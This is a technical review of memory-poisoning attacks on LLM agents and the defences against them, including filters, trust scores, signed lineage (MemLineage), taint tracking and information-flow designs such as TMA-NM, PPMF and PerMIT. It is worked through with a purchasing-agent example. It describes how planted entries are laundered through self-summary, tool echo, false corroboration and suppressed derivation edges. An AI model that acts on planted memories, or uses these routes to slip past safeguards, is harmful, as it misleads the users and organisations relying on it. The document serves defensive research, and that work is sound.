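Researchers staged both of these attacks, but there is also evidence from everyday use. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) cites a February 2026 finding by Microsoft's Defender team. Over 60 days, the team identified 31 companies in 14 industries that were planting entries in AI assistants' memory. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning", a name that suggests self-promotion more than sabotage. The most obvious threat to a purchasing agent is a supplier that promotes itself this way.

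### Content filters and trust scores

A first defence is to inspect content before the agent saves it. Such filters work best on text that openly tells the agent what to do. Dash and colleagues tested four filters made for prompt injection. The best caught 84.44% of the overt attacks but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not improve its results.

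Dong and colleagues found that a filter's instructions could be too narrow or too broad. With a prompt that described the attack on patient records, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it flagged 53 of the shopping attack queries, but also 34 of 50 legitimate queries on MIMIC-III.

Planted documents that resemble company policy are harder still to detect. Ahad and colleagues built a reporting system in which three agents share one store, and let the attacker upload one document. The attack succeeds if the agents' reports include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules forbid. Two of four safety classifiers, one of them trained specifically on memory poisoning, flagged none of the 70 planted documents at any stage. According to the abstract, none of the four detected anything, but in the detailed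 results the other two flagged 20% and 30% of the finished reports.

A trust score replaces the yes-or-no filter with a number, and the system saves only entries that score above a threshold. Sunil and colleagues tested this defence with two models. With GPT-4o-mini, none of the 23 candidate entries scored above 0.4 out of 1, and the system rejected them all, which left the agent with no long-term memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were planted.

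Sunil and colleagues conclude that developers must calibrate the threshold carefully, because a strict one blocks everything and a loose one misses subtle attacks. But both runs used the default settings, so the difference between them came from the model, not the threshold. In the Gemini run, every accepted entry, planted or legitimate, scored exactly 1.0, so no threshold could have separated them. This happened even though the scoring could compare the agent's answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a purchasing agent would not have.

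The same defence lowers an entry's trust as it ages, which would favour the web page note over the company's older decision. Forcepoint proposes more ways to handle a risky entry. The system can reject it, quarantine it, ask the user to confirm it or mark it as untrusted. Marking it keeps the information available, and origin labels develop this idea by limiting what an entry may authorise based on its source.

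### When poisoning looks like a change of mind

Suppose an auditor sees that the agent refused Vendor B in session 1 and ordered from it in session 4, giving the vendor's approved status as its reason. Nothing in that sequence is suspicious, because an agent that legitimately revises a decision also receives new information and then chooses differently. Gradual changes are even harder to notice. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, describes 2,614 simulated attacks that Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary helped analyse. Some, including those that shifted the agent's behaviour slowly, looked normal at each step and became apparent only in later interactions.

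The agent's explanation may make the changed decision look more legitimate. In 59 of the 65 cases that met Ahad and colleagues' criteria for a valid attack, the agent took the planted document for company policy and cited it in its reasoning as authority for including the forbidden identifiers. In the other six cases, the agent complied without mentioning the document, so an auditor searching its reasoning for a suspicious source would have missed them.

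Investigators may then blame the model. Ahad and colleagues applied three existing methods for tracing agent failures to 64 cases in which a planted document had caused the harm. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, another attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. A company that trusted the first method would retrain or replace its model and leave the document in the store, where the next model would retrieve it too.

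Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that an audit of the model and its session logs cannot distinguish the two causes, since a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same logs. The proof does not cover an auditor who can change the store. Their test removes entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task until the harm disappears. It found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios.

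In session 4, such a test could identify the entry behind the order but could not establish whether the agent was right to rely on it. Ahad and colleagues knew in advance that the identifiers were forbidden, whereas an order to Vendor B may be proper. Removing either R2 or the web page note from the store could reverse the order, and the auditor would still have to establish which of the two came from a source entitled to change the company's decision.

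## MemLineage: signed memories with a record of what they were derived from

An auditor checking whether R2 or the web page should have been able to change the company's decision needs a record of where each entry came from that survives summarising. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system designed to keep such a record. The system signs each entry, keeps a log that exposes tampering, and records which earlier entries the agent was reading when it wrote a new one. Before a risky tool call, an action gate (a check outside the model that allows or refuses the call) traces the memories behind the call back through earlier entries to look for untrusted sources.

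### What an entry contains

In MemLineage, the purchasing agent's note from session 2 would look roughly like this:

| Field | Content for the web page note |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number |
| Content | "Vendor B is the approved supplier" |
| Writer | The purchasing agent |
| Source hash | A fingerprint of the web page's text |
| Context hash | A fingerprint of everything in the prompt at the time of writing |
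| Trust level | 3 (external) |
| Parents and weights | The entry for the web page, with weight 1 |
| Timestamp and nonce | The time of writing and a random number used only once |
| Signature | Covers all the other fields |

The fingerprints come from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value. Changing one letter of the web page would produce a completely different value. The trust level runs from 0 to 3, with higher numbers meaning less trust. Level 0 is for trusted material, such as the user's own requests, level 1 is for entries derived from trusted sources, level 2 is for entries derived from untrusted ones, and level 3 is for external content.

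Each writer signs its entries with a private key. When a later session retrieves an entry, the software checks the signature using the writer's public key, which it looks up in a registry, and discards the entry if the check fails. Because the signature covers the trust level and the list of parents, an intruder without the agent's key cannot relabel the web page note as trusted.

### How the log exposes tampering

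Signatures protect entries one at a time, so they don't reveal when one is deleted. Anyone who obtains the agent's key can sign an altered version of an entry. MemLineage therefore also adds every entry to an append-only log, following a standard for website certificates described in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013).

The log is a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. At the bottom is one hash per entry, which MemLineage computes from the entry's identifier and signature. The software joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until a single value, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes $\ell_1$ to $\ell_4$,

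$$\text{root} = H\big(H(\ell_1 \parallel \ell_2) \parallel H(\ell_3 \parallel \ell_4)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\parallel$ joins two values. Suppose $\ell_1$ belongs to the session 1 decision, and someone replaces that decision with a newly signed version. The change alters $\ell_1$, then the hash of the first pair, then the root. Anyone who kept the old root can see that the log no longer matches it.

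Checking one entry doesn't require the whole log. For the session 1 decision, $\ell_2$ and $H(\ell_3 \parallel \ell_4)$ are enough to recompute the root. The number of values needed grows with the logarithm of the log's length. *Right to History*, a 2026 proposal for recording agents' actions, cites a result by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events is only 3 KB. To delete an entry, MemLineage adds a marker with the reason and leaves the original in the log.

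The protection depends on keeping the root out of an attacker's reach. MemLineage stores it on the machine that runs the agent, and Ouyang and Hou assume that nobody has compromised that machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which logs authorisation decisions in a chain of hashes, has the same weakness, because an administrator can rewrite the entire log undetected unless someone keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) solves this by periodically publishing a 32-byte root on a public blockchain.

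### Why a valid signature is not enough

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, proposes to eliminate poisoning of document databases by signing every stored embedding and discarding any that are unsigned or altered. This would stop an intruder who writes directly to the database. But in most of the attacks described earlier, the agent saved the planted content itself. When the purchasing agent condenses the web page into "Vendor B is an approved supplier", it signs a sentence it wrote, so the signature is genuine even though the claim came from outside.

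Ouyang and Hou show the problem in a two-session workflow. In the first session, an agent summarises an outside vendor's document and saves the summary under the user's key. In the second, the agent retrieves only the summary and proposes to send an email because of it. With signatures alone, the summary counts as trusted and has no record of its source, so the email goes out. MemLineage keeps the link from the summary to the document, labels the summary as external and blocks the email.

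### How the untrusted label spreads

MemLineage stores these links as a derivation graph. An edge runs from entry $p$ to entry $c$ if $p$ was in the model's context when the agent wrote $c$. The edge has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of how strongly $p$ influenced $c$. If the weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the edge counts as strong. The new entry takes the worst trust level among its strongly linked parents:

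$$\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \mathrm{trust}(p)$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of parents, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The summary from session 3, "Vendor B is an approved supplier; earlier delivery problems resolved", has two parents, R2 and the web page note. If R2 has level 0, the note has level 3 and both edges are strong, the summary gets level 3. The rule catches the laundering, but it also treats the half of the summary that came from R2 as external.

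Ouyang and Hou prove a theorem, Untrusted-Path Persistence, about this rule. For any chain of entries $p_0 \to p_1 \to \dots \to p_k = c$, if $\mathrm{trust}(p_0) \geq 2$ and $w(p_i, p_{i+1}) > \tau$ at every step, then $\mathrm{trust}(c) \geq 2$. Repeatedly summarizing an untrusted source therefore cannot produce a trusted memory as long as every link is strong. The proof is by induction. If an entry has level 2 or higher and its link to the next entry is strong, the maximum for the next entry includes that level, so the next entry's level cannot be lower.

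The guarantee ends at the first weak or missing link. An entry with no strong parents gets level 0, the same as the user's own requests. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, charges that attackers can exploit this by suppressing the edges. Much therefore depends on how the system estimates the weights, and Ouyang and Hou propose three methods:

- The coarse method gives weight 1 to every entry that was in the context. It catches every recorded influence but also blames entries that had none.
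- A second language model scores how much each parent influenced the new entry. This costs an extra model call for each write, and a parent could contain text designed to manipulate the score.
- The third method reads the internal attention values of the model that wrote the entry. It requires a model whose weights are open, and Ouyang and Hou report no results for it.

The coarse method could also penalise R2. If the web page note is in the context when the agent saves its note on R2, the R2 note becomes external too, even if the agent ignored the web page.

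### How the safe threshold falls with each summary

Scores from a second model may fall as summaries build on earlier summaries. Ouyang and Hou work through a case in which the first edge has a weight of 0.9 and each later edge has 0.7 times the weight of the one before:

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

The external label survives $K$ steps only if the weight of every edge along the way exceeds $\tau$. The last edge is the weakest, so the condition is $\tau < w_K$.

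| Steps ($K$) | Weight of the last edge | Highest tested threshold at which the label survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.309 | Not tested |
| 5 | 0.216 | 0.10 |

Raising the threshold makes the system less safe, because more edges count as weak. A company that tested a single summary and set the threshold to 0.50 would lose the label at the third summary, where the weight is 0.441, and the memory would then count as trusted.

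Ouyang and Hou state that five steps need a threshold of at most 0.10, whereas a one-step test would suggest 0.30. Their results don't support the 0.30 figure. They tested thresholds of 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 1, and the label survived one step at 0.50. The highest tested threshold that worked for three steps was 0.30. For five steps, 0.10 worked and 0.30 failed, and they tested nothing in between. By the formula, any threshold below 0.9 is safe for one step, and any below about 0.216 is safe for five.

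These limits are only as reliable as the assumed weights, which came from a script rather than a language model. Real scores could fall faster or fluctuate, so a company would have to measure them before choosing a threshold. With the coarse method, every edge has weight 1, so any threshold below 1 preserves the label at any depth.

### From retrieval to the action gate

When a session retrieves an entry, the software checks the entry's signature and its place in the log. It then inserts the entry into the context between markers that contain its identifier and trust level. The gate reads these markers and doesn't rely on the model to report which memories it used.

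When the model proposes a sensitive call, such as a payment or an email, the gate finds the retrieved entries that the call's arguments mention and uses the lowest trust level among them. It also applies rules to individual arguments. For example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user may determine who receives a payment, but a to-do item in an outside document may not. If a call fails these checks, the gate refuses it, asks the user, or removes the untrusted entries and lets the model try again, depending on the settings. It can also replace only the disputed argument with a value from a trusted source.

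Rules for individual arguments let the agent complete more of its work than a gate that refuses every call when the context contains untrusted material. In 13 simulated tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, the agent completed none with the gate and nine with the argument rules, which still blocked the attacker's values in all 13.

### What the tests covered

The main test used a deterministic harness, which replays fixed attacks without a live language model. It tested three defences against three attacks, the first two modelled on the published attacks AgentPoison and MemoryGraft.

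| Defence | Planted entry from an unregistered writer | Planted entry under the agent's key | Untrusted text that the agent summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage, coarse method | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Ouyang and Hou repeated the test 1,000 times and got identical results, as expected from a deterministic program, so the repetitions add no evidence about real agents. They designed the third attack specifically to separate the effect of signatures from that of lineage. The table shows only that the rules work as intended when the attacks and weights are fixed.

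They then ran the two-session workflow with live models. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model's call went through, but the samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals extend to 16% and 28%, respectively. GPT-5.2 never attempted the call, even without a defence.

The remaining live tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text hidden in an agent's data can divert it from the user's task. Ouyang and Hou chose six combinations of a banking task and an attack. Under the default profile, one of the six attacks succeeded without a defence and none did with MemLineage. They then deliberately made the agent vulnerable by having it treat workflow records in tool results as trusted instructions, and they planted a record that looked like a payment order. All six attacks now succeeded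 without a defence, and again none did with MemLineage. The second comparison shows that the gate can block these attacks even when the model doesn't resist them, but the measured benefit for an ordinary agent is only the one attack blocked under the default profile.

AgentDojo has no memory that lasts across sessions, so these runs tested the gate but not the derivation graph. The trusted bill details also came from the benchmark's own answer data, whereas a working system would need verified connections to its bank and invoices.

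An agent can block an attack and still fail to complete the user's task. Under the vulnerable profile, an agent whose gate only refused calls completed two of six tasks, the same as with no defence. Replacing the disputed arguments raised this to four. Under the default profile, the agent completed five with replacement. For refusal alone under this profile, Ouyang and Hou report four in their results but two in their discussion.

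The MemLineage paper also tests ways around its design. Attacks succeeded in three cases: when the agent saved a summary without recording its parents; when the untrusted parent had a weight of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.30; and after five summaries with falling weights. Stricter settings stopped all three. One of these settings refuses any sensitive action based on a memory without parents, but it also blocks a legitimate reminder the user saved directly.

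The checks are fast. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and verifying and tagging eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a typical model call. If a second model scores the weights, its call adds to these times. Producing a log proof took 18 times as long with 256 entries as with 16, so an agent with years of memories would need a more efficient way to produce them.

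### NeuroTaint: tracking influence without signed labels

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which also tracks untrusted content across sessions. It saves a label with each memory that came from an untrusted source and restores the label when a later session retrieves that memory. It analyses the agent's records after a run, so it can help explain an action but cannot prevent it.

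For each sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint first checks whether the call's arguments contain text that matches the source or has a similar meaning. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source. This second step can catch a memory that changes which tool the agent uses without leaving any of its wording in the call. MemLineage's gate could miss such a memory because it matches entries to the call's arguments. The language model's answer is a prediction, and is less reliable than rerunning the task without the memory.

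Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content was meant to influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an earlier system that doesn't keep its labels between sessions, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were 0.928 and 0.522. TaintBench concentrates on the kinds of influence NeuroTaint was built to find. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark for unsafe actions, the two systems performed almost equally.

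Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses occurred because the meaning had become too faint to match, usually after repeated paraphrasing. A purchasing agent that condenses its notes every few sessions would create the same conditions. NeuroTaint's worst result for any framework was with Mem0, where it missed three cases in ten.

NeuroTaint stores its labels as ordinary metadata. Ouyang and Hou object that anyone who can write to the memory store unnoticed could change them. An intruder could mark the web page note as trusted, and a later audit would accept the label. In MemLineage, the same change would invalidate the signature.

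### Vendor B: an authentic decision with an outdated premise

MemLineage handles the web page well. The note from session 2 was derived from an external source, so if the agent cites it in session 4 to justify an order from Vendor B, the gate can block the call or refer it to a person. The company could also set a rule that only its purchasing policy may determine the vendor.

The decision based on R1 causes the opposite problem. In session 1, the agent signs the decision and records R1 as its parent. If the company classes its delivery reports as trusted, R1 has trust level 0. In session 4, the signature still verifies, the log still contains the entry, and R1's trust level is unchanged. The entry therefore passes every check, although R2 replaced R1 in session 3.

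R2 changes none of this because the agent wrote the decision before R2 arrived, so R2 is not one of the decision's parents. The propagation rule depends on how far the system trusts each parent's source, not on whether the parent is still current. Marking R1 as deleted wouldn't help either, since the rule doesn't use deletion markers. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) likewise lists the truth of a record among the things that cryptography cannot establish.

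The gate can't catch the error either, because leaving Vendor B out doesn't involve a tool call. If the agent orders from Vendor C, the gate searches for memories that mention the details of that order, and the exclusion of Vendor B may not be among them. In the same way, a note planted by a competitor could make Vendor B lose the order without triggering the gate.

The derivation graph contains the edge from R1 to the decision. MemLineage uses it to pass R1's trust level to the decision when the decision is written to memory. To reopen the decision in session 3, the software would have to detect that R2 replaces R1 and then follow the edges from R1 to everything the agent had concluded from it.

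## TMA-NM and related designs: limiting what a memory may authorise by where it came from

Louck, who proposed TMA-NM in June 2026, rejects MemLineage's reliance on derivation edges. When the agent writes an entry, TMA-NM fixes what that entry may authorise, based on the channel its content came through. Only independent trusted sources or the user can raise that authority later. PPMF (July 2026) and PerMIT (October 2026) pursue the same aim by other means. All three build on information-flow control, an older computer security technique that labels data and restricts what a program may do with it based on the label.

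### Labels on data: FIDES and CaMeL

The simplest integrity labels, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out, are $T$ for trusted and $U$ for untrusted. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the less trusted label:

$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U, \qquad U \sqcup U = U$$

A policy then states which labels each tool accepts. For example, a company could require that the vendor's name in a purchase order carry the label $T$.

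This is awkward with language models, because anything in the context window may influence anything the model writes. A single web page makes the whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks every later order. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the page out of the context by storing it in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. If the planner needs something from the page, it can question a second, quarantined model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. When the format allows only yes or no, a malicious page can only flip the answer.

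On the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were active. With GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under policy enforcement. Attacks succeeded again when the policies were off, so hiding text mainly helps an agent stay useful under a strict policy.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A quarantined model extracts data from documents, and an interpreter runs the program, tagging each value with its sources and permitted readers and checking a policy before every tool call. A malicious page can change a variable's value but cannot add a step to the plan.

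FIDES and CaMeL protect a single session. If the purchasing agent saves the web page's claim and the memory store keeps the text without its label, session 4 starts with a clean context, and the saved claim looks like the agent's own.

### Three ways to launder an origin

Louck describes three ways in which an entry can lose the mark of its untrusted origin:

- Self-summary: the agent rewrites the web page in its own words and saves the result as its own note.
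- Tool echo: the agent passes the claim to a trusted tool, such as the company's report generator, and the claim comes back inside a company document.
- False corroboration: an attacker puts the claim on several pages, and a system that counts agreeing sources mistakes them for a consensus.

In none of these cases has anyone with authority over purchasing endorsed Vendor B. Louck calls a defence $D$ malleable if there is an entry $x$ and a sequence $\tau$ of such steps for which

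$$D(\tau(x)) \sqsupset D(x)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the authority the defence assigns to the entry, on a scale from untrusted through agent to trusted. A filter based on text is malleable because a paraphrase changes the text, and a defence that follows derivation edges is also malleable if a paraphrase or an echo can remove the edge.

In Louck's tests, no blocking threshold stopped every laundering attack without also stopping legitimate actions. A model rated entries from 0 to 100 for malice, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked an entry. The strictest threshold stopped all the attacks but also every legitimate action. Among the tested thresholds that allowed all legitimate actions, the best still let through 25.9% of the attacks.

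### How TMA-NM decides

TMA-NM places a trusted software monitor between the agent and its memory. The monitor labels each new entry by the channel it arrived through, regardless of any claims in the text. Outside content cannot authorise anything. The agent's own notes may inform its reasoning, while content from the user or a trusted tool may support an action such as a payment.

The monitor also labels any note the agent derives from untrusted material as untrusted, however harmless the note reads. It treats a tool's result as trusted if the tool is on an approved list and all of its inputs were trusted. This stops the echo through the report generator, but other echoes can get through because the monitor checks only what goes into a tool. If a supplier database copies the web page overnight, the agent can query it using only trusted inputs and receive the planted claim as a trusted result.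 Louck considers a compromised trusted tool the main remaining risk.

An untrusted value can gain authority if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves the specific action. Independent sources must have separate identities and administrators, and must not share a data supplier. In a test where two compromised sources shared a data supplier, simply counting sources let 67% of attacks through, while checking for shared suppliers stopped them all. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded despite the check.

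Finally, the monitor records its decisions in a hash chain, which helps auditors but blocks nothing.

When the agent proposes a consequential action, such as an order, the monitor applies this rule:

1. Take the value that matters for security, such as the payee or the recipient.
2. Collect the retrieved untrusted entries that push the agent towards that value.
3. If there are none, allow the action.
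4. Otherwise, collect the independent trusted sources that license the value.
5. If there are at least two, raise the authority of the untrusted entries and allow the action.
6. If the user has approved exactly this action and the approval is unused, use it up and allow the action.
7. In all other cases, deny the action.

The approval in step 6 covers one combination of tool, value and amount, and carries a random number and a time. Changing the payee afterwards voids it. Step 5 has a more lasting effect because Louck defines authority as monotone, so it can only increase. If one of the two sources later withdrew its support for Vendor B, no step in the rule would lower the entry's authority.

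### What the theorems prove

Louck states three theorems about a small formal model of writing to memory, retrieving from it and acting. The program TLC checks them by working through every state the model can reach. The model has 3 memory slots, at most 2 sessions and a threshold of 2 trusted sources. The model is safe if no untrusted entry authorises a consequential action without 2 trusted sources or a fresh approval from the user.

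| Theorem | Claim within the model | Result from TLC |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A gate that judges by content, or by edges that depend on content, is unsafe | A failing sequence: write an untrusted entry, paraphrase it, act on it |
| T2 | Binding the origin at the time of writing is necessary | With the binding off, the model reaches an unsafe state |
| T3 | TMA-NM's rule is sufficient | All 3,270 reachable states are safe |

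To extend T3 to memory stores of any size, Louck uses an invariant, a condition that should hold before and after every step. TLC started from every state of the small model that satisfies the invariant, including states the model never reaches, and found no step that breaks it. Louck argues by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference, and leaves a fully machine-checked proof of the general case to future work.

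The proof covers less than the word "sufficient" suggests. In the model, a paraphrase can change an entry's text and edges but never its origin, and an action can run only if the safety condition holds. T3 therefore confirms that the rule is coherent when the labels are right. It doesn't show how a monitor can determine the origin of a sentence that an agent wrote after reading five documents. Passing the web page's label on to the agent's summary requires the same information a derivation edge records, namely that the page was one of the summary's sources.

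### The benchmark and its stand-in for MemLineage

Louck compared five defences on eight models from vendors including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The figures are percentages pooled over the models.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Uncorroborated legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Content scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 |
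| Lineage, in the style of MemLineage | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Content scoring and single-session control did no better against laundering than no defence. TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts on each of the four attack routes, so the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate on each route has an upper limit of 2.0%. All five allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted support. The last column shows the drawback of TMA-NM's rule, which makes legitimate actions without that support wait for the user.

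When up to eight sessions passed between planting a memory and using it, between 51% and 61% of attacks still worked on an undefended agent, but none worked on one protected by TMA-NM. The labels also survived in Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, because the monitor keeps its own record outside the store. With Mem0, the undefended agent carried out the attack in 50% of 96 episodes and the protected agent in none.

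Louck built all of the rival defences as short rules, each representing a class of system. The rule for single-session control treats everything retrieved from memory as clean. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *PerMIT* that this rule's failures don't show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail.

The description of MemLineage is partly fair. Ouyang and Hou's system does trust entries without strong edges by default, but an operator can reverse that setting. Louck tested the reversal on three models. The success rate of attacks through self-summary fell from 78% to 0%, but the rate for attacks through tool echo stayed at 74%. The system also refused every legitimate action whose provenance was inconclusive.

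The benchmark omits MemLineage's coarse method of weighting edges. MemLineage's software also links each new entry to whatever the agent retrieved last, unless the operator turns this off, and paraphrasing doesn't remove that link. The test therefore leaves out the edge that lineage tracking needs, but gives TMA-NM a correct origin label. The comparison would be more informative if both systems had to identify a summary's sources.

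A second study in the same paper uses a lineage rule that differs even more from MemLineage's. This rule lets 24.4% of blatant attacks through because it allows an entry to authorise actions even if its source is untrusted, as long as that source is correctly recorded. MemLineage's gate can refuse such entries, so that rate is little evidence of how well MemLineage works.

### PPMF: provenance for each argument

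A summary often mixes sources, and one label for the whole entry is then either too strict or too lax. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, attach provenance to the claims that matter for a tool call, such as an account, a recipient or a file. Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) follows the rule

$$\mathrm{auth}(q,m) \preceq \min\{\mathrm{auth}(o_i) : o_i \in \mathrm{supp}(q)\}$$

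where $q$ is a claim in memory $m$ and $\mathrm{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support it. A claim has no more authority than its least trusted support. The levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system.

Before a tool call, PPMF looks for the memories behind each argument. It uses explicit memory identifiers if the call has them, and otherwise matches on values such as names and addresses. If several memories match, it keeps them all and uses the trust level of the least trusted one. It then compares that level with the risk of the action. Reading requires external support, navigation requires user history, and purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require a user's confirmation.

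When Qwen2.5-14B condensed the notes, 93.3% of 30 synthetic attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with PPMF. PPMF also allowed all 12 legitimate actions, but these came with a recorded confirmation, so the test doesn't show how often PPMF would interrupt ordinary work. Notes can also misstate where content came from even when few attacks succeed. In cases adapted from AgentDojo, with a smaller Qwen model writing the notes, only 8.3% of attacks succeeded, yet 99.0% of the notes presented outside content as user history or something similar.

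The gate also depends on retrieval, because it can only count a confirmation that the search returns. With 20 irrelevant memories in the store, 79.4% of confirmed actions went through when the agent retrieved ten memories and 99.0% when it retrieved twenty.

### PerMIT: actions and reasoning

TMA-NM and PPMF let the model read untrusted memories, and they check the actions it then attempts. PerMIT also withholds the text. The main model sees only an opaque handle that reveals none of an untrusted entry's content, and a quarantined reader with no tools searches the store. To release an entry, a confirmation gate displays its exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or a verifying model accepts or rejects it. Acceptance creates a confirmed copy for a named tool, or for reading only. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main model can revise its plan as approved information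 arrives. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks on which CaMeL scored zero for utility.

They prove two properties. Action integrity means that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either text the user typed or text the user approved, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning integrity concerns everything else the model does. Take two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with the same starting state, user input, random choices and schedule, but with different untrusted content in memory. Then

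$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \implies \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

where $\mathrm{DT}$ is the full record of what the gate displayed and what the reviewer decided, and $\mathrm{Beh}$ is the model's operations, tool calls and replies. Hidden content can change the agent's behaviour only by changing something a reviewer saw or decided. An agent can satisfy the first property without the second. If a hidden note could steer which of two approved vendors the agent chose, every argument would still be an approved one.

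The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked the proofs of both properties for the single-user core, for runs of any length. Jiang and colleagues supply the Lean files only on request. The proofs for batch operations and for sharing memories among users are pen-and-paper proofs.

The experiment shows less about the gate than the proofs do. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted content lies dormant until a later session, attack success stayed between 0% and 10% on four models even when the gate approved everything. When verifying models ran the gate, no attacks were observed to succeed, but there were few left to stop. These gates also rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless requests, depending on the models.

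### Labels and approvals as assumptions

| Design | What must be true of the labels | What must be true of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| TMA-NM | The monitor sets the origin from an authenticated channel | The attacker cannot reach the user's approval channel |
| PPMF | The platform records source, confirmation and risk correctly, and the memory writer cannot change them | A recorded confirmation is genuine, and nobody tricked the user into giving it |
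| PerMIT | Labels follow the source, stored entries never change, and the gate displays them faithfully | Whoever accepts a value intends that exact value for that tool |

Xu and colleagues measured what happens when these conditions fail. When a fifth of the provenance was missing, PPMF still blocked every attack, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions succeeded. Forging 10% of confirmations raised the attack success rate to 8.8%, and understating the risk of 10% of actions raised it to 11.2%. PerMIT's condition on approvals is the hardest to guarantee, because a verifying model can accept a value that no user wants. Reasoning integrity doesn't depend on that condition, but it doesn't protect against content that a reviewer has wrongly approved.

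Correct labels would not expose the error in R1, because TMA-NM and PPMF would class the report as a trusted tool's output. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in PerMIT means provenance and authorisation, not factual correctness.

### Vendor B: when a planted note agrees with the evidence

No published test covers a case like Vendor B, so the outcomes from here on are inferences from the published rules.

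Suppose that in session 4 the agent retrieves R2 and the web page note, and proposes to order from Vendor B because of R2. TMA-NM checks the value "Vendor B". The web page note favours that value, so the order doesn't pass at step 3. R2 is the only trusted source that supports it, and counting R2 is generous, because a delivery report shows that a vendor is punctual, not that the company has approved it. The monitor requires two trusted sources, so without the user's approval it denies an order that the evidence justifies. In Louck's own tests, with a threshold of two and one trusted source, the monitor allowed no legitimate action automatically. It would ask the user for a single confirmation, and that delay can matter on an urgent order.

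Without the web page note, the same order would pass at step 3. A planted note can therefore delay the order it recommends, so a competitor could slow purchases from Vendor B by planting praise for it.

Louck also writes that values from a trusted tool need no confirmation. On that reading, R2 would be enough, but only if the monitor could determine that the agent took Vendor B from R2 and not from the note. Louck acknowledges that this requires tracking individual values through the model's processing, and leaves a full version of such tracking to future work.

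In PPMF, R2 does not affect the gate, because every purchase needs a user's confirmation and a trusted tool ranks below user confirmation. In PerMIT, R2 is a tool output, so the agent cannot read it until a reviewer releases it. If nobody does, the agent keeps following the exclusion from session 1, and the protection against planted notes also blocks the correction.

An approval establishes who authorised the order, but the next session may have no record of why. TMA-NM's approval has no field for R2. PerMIT's gate shows the source of a value, but the approval is reusable and isn't tied to a task, a purpose or a time. If the user approves "Vendor B" for the purchasing tool in session 4 and the vendor's deliveries deteriorate by session 8, the approval remains valid even though the reason for it no longer holds.

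### Orders the agent never places

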